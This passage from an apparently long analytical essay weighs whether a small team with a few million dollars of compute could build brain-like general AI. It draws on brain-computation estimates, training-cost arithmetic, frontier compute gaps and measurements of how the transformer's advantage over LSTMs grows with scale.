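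Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls the counterexample extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. One verifies it by checking that a determinant is −2 everywhere and that the map sends three different points to the same point. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, give a computer-checked proof dated the day of the announcement.

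Finding it requires choosing up to 120 coefficients for each formula, or 360 in all, that satisfy 1,329 equations. (Tao's post gives 1,299, which appears to be a mistake.) The coefficients in the example are all whole numbers from −12 to 12. There are 25³⁶⁰, or about 10⁵⁰³, ways to choose 360 such numbers.

Tao then rebuilds the example from the familiar multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial splits into such a pair in three ways, so three inputs give the same output and the map can't be reversed as a whole. An extra condition makes it reversible near each point, and restricting the inputs to a well-chosen three-dimensional slice makes them equivalent to ordinary space. Anyone who starts from this multiplication can meet the requirements one at a time. Mathematicians worked out this explanation after the discovery, so it doesn't show how Fable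 found the example, but the discovery shows that AI can make some searches much easier. AI may help less in the search for learning algorithms, because testing one takes a training run instead of a short calculation.

### Do better learning algorithms take large experiments?

Many of the ideas behind today's language models came from small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's open model Llama 3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original publication, where it gave enough detail, and noted how powerful the hardware was.

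The table lists seven of the 36 and what the same compute would cost at nanochat's price of $100 for 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Innovation | Year | Compute for experiments (FLOP) | Cost at nanochat's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (a way to cut text into tokens) | 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | $22 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $100 |
| Rotary position embedding (marks each token's place in the text) | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | $240 |
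| FlashAttention (speeds up the transformer's central calculation) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $1,600 |
| Grouped-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | $4,800 |
| Multi-head latent attention (saves more of the same memory) | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | $390,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to predict several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | $960,000 |

The transformer experiments used one machine with eight chips and about as much compute as training Karpathy's kindergartener-level nanochat model. Multi-token prediction used the most compute of the 36 innovations Barnett studied. A small team could still afford that experiment, though it might be the only one they could. Barnett estimates that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half on eight H100s, the hardware that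 trains nanochat.

However, the experiments are getting bigger. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, compute per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of an innovation roughly doubled each year. If the trend continues, the median compute per innovation will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. That would cost $2.5 million at nanochat's price per FLOP, or perhaps half as much if chips keep getting cheaper.

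Barnett's figures also cover only published experiments on ideas that worked, which leaves out failures, early attempts and most of the later work that confirmed the ideas in larger models. But some innovations might have needed less compute than researchers used, because those with plenty of chips had little reason to economise. The list excludes the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It is also limited to improvements to one line of technology, and finding a different kind of learning algorithm could take more or less compute.

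Company spending gives some idea of how much computing AI development takes beyond training the released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released. It estimates that most of the spending went on experiments, basic research, synthetic data (training text that models generate) and models that were never released.

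| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A small team that had $3 million for computing and divided it as OpenAI did would have about $290,000 for its final run.

These shares are rough. Epoch AI based the OpenAI total on press reports of documents shown to investors, and guessed that the company spread its research costs over two years. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model's family, the share falls to about 12%. The figures also measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the difference between the two is probably smaller when measured in computing operations.

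The companies may have spent more than they needed to. Denain and Wu suggest that frontier developers spend so much because they have many plausible ideas and must find out which ones work at scale. A company further behind could copy the ideas that worked and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

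A small team would hope to make up for its lack of chips by thinking harder. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether this is possible by estimating the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research compute, or how readily one can replace the other. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If it is 0, extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

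Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they counted raw compute, and −0.10, which is effectively zero, when they counted the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. The results differ because raw compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, while an experiment near the frontier became more expensive as models grew. The second result is less reliable because, for lack of data, they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on research compute as on training, which makes the number of frontier experiments constant by construction. Their study therefore can't establish whether clever people can do without large experiments, but it does show that the answer depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

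### When small experiments mislead

A small experiment can favor the wrong method when two methods improve at different rates as compute grows. Suppose an existing method's error is *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵, where *C* is compute measured in multiples of the small experiment, and a new method's error is 1.1 × *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁶. In the small experiment *C* is 1, so the new method's error is 10% higher, and a team that ran only that experiment would reject it. The new method catches up when *C*⁰·⁰¹ = 1.1, at about 14,000 times the compute. At 250,000 times, roughly the ratio of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compute to nanochat's, the old method would need about 1.8 times as much compute to match it.

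It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and choose a method whose advantage disappears at larger scales. A method with an error of 0.9 × *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁴ looks 10% better at first, but its advantage is gone by about 38,000 times the compute. This might happen with a trick that helps a model learn from scarce data, which is less useful once data is plentiful, or one that corrects a weakness larger models don't have. Whitfill and Wu say that methods that are good for GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4, but this is their intuition. To find out how common this is, researchers would have to train old and new methods side by side at several sizes.

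Some ideas can't help in a small experiment. Barnett's list includes ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's weights, and the running totals used to adjust them, among many chips. Testing it took almost no computation but required hardware equal to about 50 H100s, because a model that fits on one chip gains nothing from being divided. A small team could do without ideas like this until it wanted to train a large model.

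The usual remedy is to run experiments at several small sizes and extend the trend. But in the example above, the difference of 0.01 between the exponents changes the relative error by less than 5% over a hundredfold range of compute. Random variation between training runs could easily hide that, so the experiments have to cover a wide range, and the largest ones use most of the compute. Two entries on Barnett's list are studies of such trends. They used 1.05 × 10²³ and 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than a thousand times as much as the transformer.

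All this applies mainly to small improvements in an existing method. A new kind of algorithm might do something on a small task that existing methods can't do at any size, and then nobody would need to compare curves. The transformer is the best evidence for this on Barnett's list, since experiments on eight chips showed that it translated better than earlier methods. But those experiments didn't show that much larger transformers would write software or pass exams, and other people had to use far more compute to find that out.

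Schmidhuber's OOPS was a general method that ran on a PC and solved puzzles that defeated other learning systems of its day, but the large AI systems that followed used neural networks instead. Success on a small task may mean that a method is powerful, or only that the task suits it. Levin-style search does well when the solution is a very short program, as it is for the Towers of Hanoi.

False alarms like this could cost a small team more than the discovery itself. Suppose the team has 1,000 ideas, one of which is the real core, and 5% of the others also do well on a small test. About 50 wrong ideas would pass, and at $100,000 for each larger follow-up run, checking them all would cost $5 million. If only one wrong idea in 1,000 passed, the team would need about two follow-up runs. To get a rate that low, it would need to test for something existing methods can't do, such as inventing a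 grammar from data that contains none, as the deaf children in Nicaragua did.

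## How much computing power would a small team need?

A team that found the right algorithm would still need computing power to train a system with it. Most estimates of how much start from the human brain, the only general intelligence available for comparison. A mid-range estimate implies that training an artificial brain from birth to adulthood would cost about $2.5 million on rented chips, near the top of a small team's budget. But the estimates range from about $25,000 to $250 million, and they all assume software as good as the brain's.

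### How much computation does a brain do?

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second (FLOP/s) would be enough to do any task as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

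In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), the method he trusts most counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to calculate the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Calculating when each of the 10¹¹ neurons fires takes about as much computing power again.

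Another method scales up from a task that computers can already do. An image-recognition network uses about 10⁹ operations per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If this task occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and doing it as well as a person would take 100 times as many operations, the whole brain comes to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his estimates of the brain share and the 100-fold adjustment "very made-up". The same method applied to the retina gives 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, depending on how much one thinks the retina does.

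The brain's energy use suggests an upper limit on the computing power needed to match it. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so an ideal computer with the same power supply could do at most 7 × 10²¹ ordinary operations a second. The brain may not work by anything like ordinary operations, so this limit isn't strict, but several experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the true requirement is far lower. He also mentions two estimates, which he hasn't checked, based on how fast the brain moves information. One gives 10¹⁴ operations a second or less, and the other gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

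Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge, but not the minimum. A better design than the brain might need much less computation. On the other hand, his figures assume plenty of memory and fast connections between chips, and he suspects the experts he spoke to were more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole.

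### The cost of a lifetime of learning

Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to run a finished mind. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used his figures in a 2020 draft report to estimate how much computation it would take to train one. As Epoch AI explains, she treated the brain as proof that the amount of computation that "trained" it is enough to produce a general intelligence. Since it isn't obvious what counts as the brain's training, she considered six possibilities, which she called biological anchors.

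The lifetime anchor is the computation that one brain does while growing up, and it applies to a team that already has the equivalent of what the genome supplies. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds) comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor is the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons, and it applies to a team that has to repeat evolution's whole search. Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, by 10²⁵ FLOP/s for all the animals alive at a time, and got 10⁴¹ FLOP. That is 10¹⁷ times the lifetime figure and more than anyone could pay for.

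Byrnes (2021) reports in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* that Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. Combining all six anchors, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky rejected the whole method and expected AI sooner.

nanochat provides a recent price for the lifetime calculation. In its $100 run, each H100 did about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for a little over $3 an hour. That is roughly a third of the chip's peak speed, which the electronics site ALLPCB gives as about half of the often-quoted 1.98 × 10¹⁵. The table also shows the cost for a team that got 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and paid $2 an hour.

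| Brain's computation | 30 years of learning | Chip-hours at nanochat's speed | Cost at nanochat's price | Cost at $2 an hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10²² FLOP | 8,000 | $25,000 | $14,000 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 800,000 | $2.5 million | $1.4 million |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ FLOP | 80 million | $250 million | $140 million |

A small team could afford the hardware for the first row, which a graduate student could borrow, but not for the last, which would take a large company. Whether the team can afford the hardware it needs therefore depends on a number that neuroscientists can't estimate to within a factor of 10,000.

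Cotra expected computers to learn less efficiently than brains, so she multiplied the lifetime figure by a factor centred on 1,000. That gives 10²⁷ FLOP, or $2.5 billion at nanochat's price. She chose this factor partly because many neural networks already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and because making an artefact tends to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy as growing its natural counterpart. She also thought that if 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, some company would have built a transformative system already. DeepMind had used 10²³ FLOP in 2019 to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft.

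Byrnes answers that no company could run an algorithm that nobody had invented, which is fair if the core is missing. Byrnes also objects that the factor of 1,000 double-counts a handicap, because Carlsmith's estimate already converts neurons into computer operations. That is right about hardware, but the estimate assumes the right software, so a penalty for software worse than the brain's wouldn't be double counting.

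### Byrnes's case for one gaming card

In a later essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) argues for much less hardware, giving a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. At the time, the median answer on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, several thousand times what the card can do. Yudkowsky goes further and wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually run AGI on a home computer from 1995, though learning how might take them centuries.

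Byrnes uses the low end of Carlsmith's ranges, at most 10¹⁴ signals a second and one operation per signal, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to the card's 8.3 × 10¹³. Byrnes thinks even that is too high, because imitating neurons is an inefficient way to run their algorithm. For comparison, one programmer's perfectly faithful imitation of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz, needed a 3-gigahertz PC. Rougher imitations that played the same games had run on 25-megahertz PCs, which are 120 times slower. Byrnes suggests that the saving for the brain might be about 100-fold, but admits to offering no justification for the number.

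Brains are also inefficient at tasks they didn't evolve for. Christiano has remarked that a brain much smaller than an insect's could beat people at chess. Byrnes did a rough check and found that a superhuman chess network probably has fewer than 50 million weights, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. People probably use their brains more efficiently for science than for chess, but nobody knows how much more.

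Memory is a weaker part of the case. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes, equivalent to learning 100 bits every second for 25 years. A 4090 can read that much data 100 times a second. Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a commenter mentioned Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes says this hardly affects the conclusion, but a 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so holding the full 100 would take five cards.

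Another commenter accepts the figure of 10¹⁴ signals but thinks the card would process them inefficiently. Graphics cards reach their advertised speed on dense blocks of numbers, and the brain's connections are sparse, so most of the card's work would be multiplying by zero. This commenter estimates that the task would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on such hardware, and that fetching the data would take 100 cards. Byrnes replies that a well-written program could store the brain's knowledge far more compactly. The commenter answers that compact storage takes more computation to use. They didn't settle the question, and probably nobody can without knowing the algorithm.

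The 10¹⁴ FLOP/s bound alone doesn't support the claim that one card could also *train* the system. Twenty years of computation at that rate is 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would take the card 24 years, or about six at the lower precision common in AI. The extra 100-fold saving would cut this to between three weeks and three months. Byrnes's small training budget therefore depends on that saving, which has no justification. *Foom & Doom 1* puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers were using for LLMs in 2022.

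Even if Byrnes is wrong about the single card, a small team could still have enough computing power. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI hardware, thinks training would take about 1,000 graphics processors because of the memory it requires. Renting that many H100s for a month costs about $2.3 million.

### The gap between a small team and a frontier developer

The compute gap is how many times more training compute a frontier developer uses than a small team:

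gap = frontier training compute / small team's training compute

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. A small team with 10²⁴ FLOP would have about 1/500 of that. If it used current methods plus one new insight, the insight would have to make training about 500 times as efficient just to match Grok 4.

The real gap is probably larger, because companies have mostly stopped publishing these numbers. The published estimates are also rough. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, with a likely range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest run by December 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the gap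 would be about 5,000-fold.

Experiments widen the gap. If the team spent the same share of its $3 million on experiments as OpenAI did in 2024, it would have only $290,000 left for the final run. That would buy about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and Grok 4 alone took more than 4,000 times as much.

A small team with a fixed budget would fall further behind its rivals if it waited for cheaper chips. The cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year while their compute has grown fivefold, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. The team's compute would therefore grow 1.4-fold a year while its rivals' grew fivefold, widening the gap by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, a 500-fold gap would grow to about 6,000-fold in two years.

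The most expensive known training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database. At nanochat's rental price, Grok 4's compute would cost $1.25 billion. The chart's figures are lower partly because they include only energy and hardware wear during the run, not a cloud company's profit.

Many developers have already done large training runs. The first model in Epoch AI's database above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Each would have used at least 100 times as much compute as the small team. A lifetime's worth of computation is a minor expense for these companies. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, or $2.5 million about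 every half hour.

### Does the brain show that the gap can be closed?

If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a person grows up using a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. So the brain shows that a learner with the necessary efficiency is physically possible. But the size of the difference depends on the same uncertain estimate of the brain's computing speed. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, a person uses 50,000 times less compute than Grok 4's training did, and at 10¹⁷, only five times less.

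The brain may also be more efficient with data than with computation. A commenter under Byrnes's 2023 essay estimates that the brain's language areas do 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP over about 30 years, while OpenAI used 3 × 10²³ to train GPT-3. GPT-3 therefore used 30 to 300 times as much computation, but it learned from almost 1,000 times as much text. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell similarly estimates a 30-year human "training run" at 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP and argues that neural networks trained with that much computation already capture much of human ability, though not all. If they are right, copying the brain might give a team a system that learns from far less data without closing a 500-fold gap in compute. The comparison doesn't cover abilities that language models lack at any size, which matter most to Byrnes.

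A first version probably wouldn't be as efficient as the brain. Byrnes thinks a small team could find the equivalent of the brain's evolved settings by trial and error, but every trial takes research compute. Byrnes's estimates also exclude early versions. The 2021 essay makes an exception for the first "thrown-together implementations", and the 75% figure is for hardware needs three years after it becomes widely known how to build the system. If the estimates are wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, Byrnes thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will overlook something that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with bigger computers.

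If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a first version that was a tenth as efficient would cost $25 million to train, more than a small team could afford. One that was a thousandth as efficient would need 10²⁷ FLOP, twice as much as was used to train Grok 4. Byrnes replies that researchers run most experiments on small clusters, so a startup or university group might find the method and improve it on the hardware it had. That could happen if the method learned something impressive with much less than a human lifetime of training. Otherwise, the team would have to make it efficient before knowing whether it worked.

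### Failed runs and slow lessons

Byrnes expects a team to need only one or two full-length runs, plus many smaller studies. He believes OpenAI did just one full run for GPT-3. But OpenAI was enlarging a kind of model it had already built. With a new algorithm, each full run might have, say, a one-in-five chance of working. The team would then need five runs on average, which would cost $12.5 million.

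Stopping bad runs early would save most of this. Children usually begin to talk by age two, so a team might abandon any system that had learned no language after the equivalent of two years, having spent about $170,000. Four such failures and one complete run would cost $3.2 million. Byrnes adds that a team may be able to repair a partly trained system instead of starting again. These savings are smaller if the flaw shows up late, as in a system that talks like a child but never learns to plan like an adult.

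Even if a small team could afford the computing, training might take too long. AlphaStar's training took 14 days. At the same rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would take 140 days, and the system would process about 80 seconds of experience every second. Running that fast requires dividing the work efficiently among many chips. By one measure of communication speed, supercomputers in 2015 weren't quite able to simulate a brain even in real time. But Byrnes points out that most of the brain's connections are short, so if each of 400 chips handled a cube of brain 13.5 millimetres across, the traffic between chips might be about 1,000 times lower than that measure implies.

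Faster chips can't speed up experience that happens in real time. A robot learning to handle objects has to wait for them to fall, and a person talking to it can't talk 80 times faster. If the system needed 20,000 hours of such experience in sequence, training would take at least 2.3 years. Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely under current conditions (*Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*). Byrnes expects videos, books and virtual worlds to supply nearly all the experience, with a little real-world practice at the end. Language models have learned a great deal from text alone, which supports this, though a brain-like system might not learn the same way.

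If several robots could learn at the same time and pool what they learned, the wait would be shorter. People can't merge their memories, so the brain provides no evidence that its algorithm would allow this.

### Running many copies

A single human-level system would add only one worker, so the team would need many copies to do the work of a large organisation. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and nanochat's speed, each copy would need about three H100s and cost $9 an hour. A thousand copies would cost $9,000 an hour, so $3 million would last two weeks. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, each copy would cost $900 an hour, which is more than most human experts charge.

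Cheap training makes this problem worse. The compute needed to train a brain-like system through a 30-year childhood would run only 30 adult copies for a year. The ratio is much higher for language models. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has suggested that the compute used to train a human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for a year. A company that had paid for such a training run would already have the hardware for an enormous workforce, while a team that had trained a brain-like system for $2.5 million would have enough for only a small one.

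Copies of the system might get cheaper after training. According to Epoch AI, a gaming card that costs less than $2,500 can run language models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier, although training models of that quality takes far more hardware. If the new system also fitted on one such card, the cards for a thousand copies would cost less than $2.5 million, which a small team might be able to afford. *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, by Epoch AI's Jason Li (2026), estimates that the memory on those chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they were based on frontier models, or billions if they were based on efficient open models.

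In either case, whoever has more chips can run more copies. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At three chips per copy, OpenAI could run almost 600,000 copies if it had the program and used the chips for nothing else.

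## How large a jump has a single idea produced?

To match Grok 4 with 10²⁴ FLOP, a small team would need an idea that made training about 500 times as efficient. The closest precedent in language models is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Estimates of how much it improved training efficiency range from 7-fold to about 350-fold. They differ mainly because a transformer's advantage over older networks grows with training compute, so the same idea can help a company with data centres far more than a team with a few chips.

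### The average rate of progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured how quickly training methods improved between 2012 and 2023. They collected 231 models, mostly from published papers, with scores for how well each one predicts text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error *L* to its number of weights *N* and the number of tokens *D* it learned from:

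*L* = *L*₀ + *a*/*N*ᵅ + *b*/*D*ᵝ

The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as it is trained on more text. *L*₀ is the error that even a perfect model would make. The data were too noisy to estimate *L*₀, so the preferred version of the formula leaves it out. To represent progress, Ho and colleagues let each weight and each token count for more every year, by a constant percentage, and looked for the percentages that best fitted the scores. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each by predicting the scores of models left out of the fit.

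In the version Ho and colleagues prefer, the compute needed to reach a given score halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. People usually round it to threefold, which compounds to roughly their headline gain of 22,000-fold over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. They warn that this figure is an extrapolation and that they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

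The formula also assumes that all developers had equally good methods in any given year. If the developers with the best methods also had the most compute, the formula can attribute the effect of one to the other. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

To estimate the transformer's effect, Ho and colleagues gave the 103 transformers in their data a separate multiplier. They found a 7.2-fold gain in efficiency, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, which equals a little under two years of progress at threefold a year. They also mention an earlier comparison on French translation, in which a transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 method. The overall trend shows only weak signs of the transformer's effect. When they let the rate of progress change at the start of 2017, progress looked clearly faster afterwards,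 but moving the change to any other year from 2016 to 2020 made most of the difference disappear.

### Why the transformer became more valuable

A single multiplier can't show whether an idea helps large models more than small ones. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained their own models to find out. They began with ablations, in which they replaced one part of a modern method with an older version and measured how much more compute they needed to get the same result. The parts they replaced in a small transformer included its way of marking word order and the rule for adjusting its weights. Most of these changes increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

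The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them, including the gain from switching to the transformer, would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old one. Including published estimates for better text, better tokens and mixture-of-experts (a design in which only part of the network works on each token) brings the total to about 76-fold, and 22,000 is nearly 300 times larger than that.

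Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the shortfall by scale. Before the transformer, the leading design was the LSTM, which reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of model at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights. After they subtracted the unavoidable error, the remaining error fell faster with training compute, *C*, for transformers (as *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁹³) than for LSTMs (as *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷).

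The small difference between these exponents matters more as compute grows. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute that grows as *C* to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The transformer's advantage, which is the ratio of the two, therefore grows as *C*⁰·³⁹, or 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in *C*. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a low level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the curves gives about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and 352-fold at those of 2023.

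The other idea whose benefit grew with scale was a correction to a rule of thumb for dividing extra compute between a bigger model and more text. Under the rule, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as big and use only 1.9 times as much text. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla team showed that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, so each would roughly triple.

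The correction to Kaplan's rule is about as short as an idea can be, and following it takes no new code. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, it saves about a fifth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, but it cuts the compute needed 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, and about sevenfold at 10²³. Kaplan's group had gone wrong partly because they worked with small models. Anyone who compared the two rules on a few chips would have seen little reason to prefer either.

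On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct for 2023. The other improvements contribute a factor of 2.6. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the improvements together produce only about a 20-fold gain.

The figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the largest transformer in these experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, some 65,000 times less than the budget to which the results are extrapolated. The total of 3,360-fold would fall to 485-fold if the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and rise to 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger. The LSTMs may also have done worse because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any learning how to scale LSTMs.

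Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 study, adds in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the effect of scale might itself change with scale. Still, other researchers have found signs of the same pattern. Droppo and Elibol found that transformers improved faster with size than LSTMs in speech modelling, and Sanderson and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at 20-fold to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, but the figure of 352 could easily be several times too high or too low.

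### What such an idea is worth to a small team

Suppose a small team and a developer with 500 times as much compute both adopt a method that improves on today's as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. The developer's efficiency gain would be about 11 times the team's (500⁰·³⁹). So if the idea is public, it helps the team in absolute terms but leaves it further behind the developer. Gundlach and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the past decade, in which better algorithms made frontier developers tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers gained little more from better algorithms than from better hardware.

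The same figures are much more encouraging if the team keeps the idea secret. The 10²⁴ FLOP that a small team could buy today is about 80 times the budget Gundlach and colleagues assume for 2023. (Their budget follows the trend for notable models, which is well below the budgets of the largest models.) On their curves, a sensibly balanced transformer already had about a 1,300-fold advantage at the 2023 budget, and it would have a larger one at 10²⁴ FLOP. A team that had the only transformers could therefore match a rival that used LSTMs and had 500 times its compute. This is probably the best historical evidence that one idea could be enough, although it relies on an untested part of the curve.

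For a similar jump to happen again, current methods would have to be as far from the best possible as LSTMs were. The new idea's advantage would also have to appear at a scale the team could reach, which includes 10²⁰ FLOP but not 10²⁶.

The other developers would also have to miss the idea, and there is reason to doubt that they would. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), an essay by the research group Forethought, points out that ideas of this kind get easier to notice as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by 100-fold, rather than the 1,000-fold of a well-built one, and anyone who tried it on a large cluster could hardly overlook the result. A small team looking at an early, clumsy version might see no gain at all.

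But the longer it takes for someone to try the idea, the bigger the eventual jump, as Ngo also argued. The essay's example is an algorithm that gives a threefold gain if found today and a 100-fold gain if found later, when there is more compute to run it on.

Other recent work suggests that the transformer isn't the only idea whose advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but the essay cites two later estimates, one of sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and one of 20-fold at 10²⁰. They can't both be right about the size of the gain, but both show it rising with compute. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which produced the recent reasoning models, also seems to work badly on models below a certain size, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. No one has measured this effect as cleanly as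 the transformer's advantage.

Other ideas help less as compute grows. Filtering out poor text helps small models, which have little room for it, but one study the essay cites found that with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. Tricks like this might suit a small team, but they would not help it catch up, because their benefit disappears before a model reaches frontier scale.

Using an earlier version of the Gundlach figures, the essay estimates that algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, given the actual growth in compute. If nobody had been able to buy more compute and every training run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it estimates that the gain would have been 155-fold, nearly all of it from the transformer.

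### A 500-fold gain in years

At a rate of threefold a year, a 500-fold gain equals about 5.7 years of ordinary algorithmic progress (log 500 / log 3). The newest measurement gives a much slower rate, so the same gain would equal many more years of progress.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, compares the gains from better training recipes and better text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public recipe for training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and gave them ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better text produced a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Together they produced a gain of about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would suggest.

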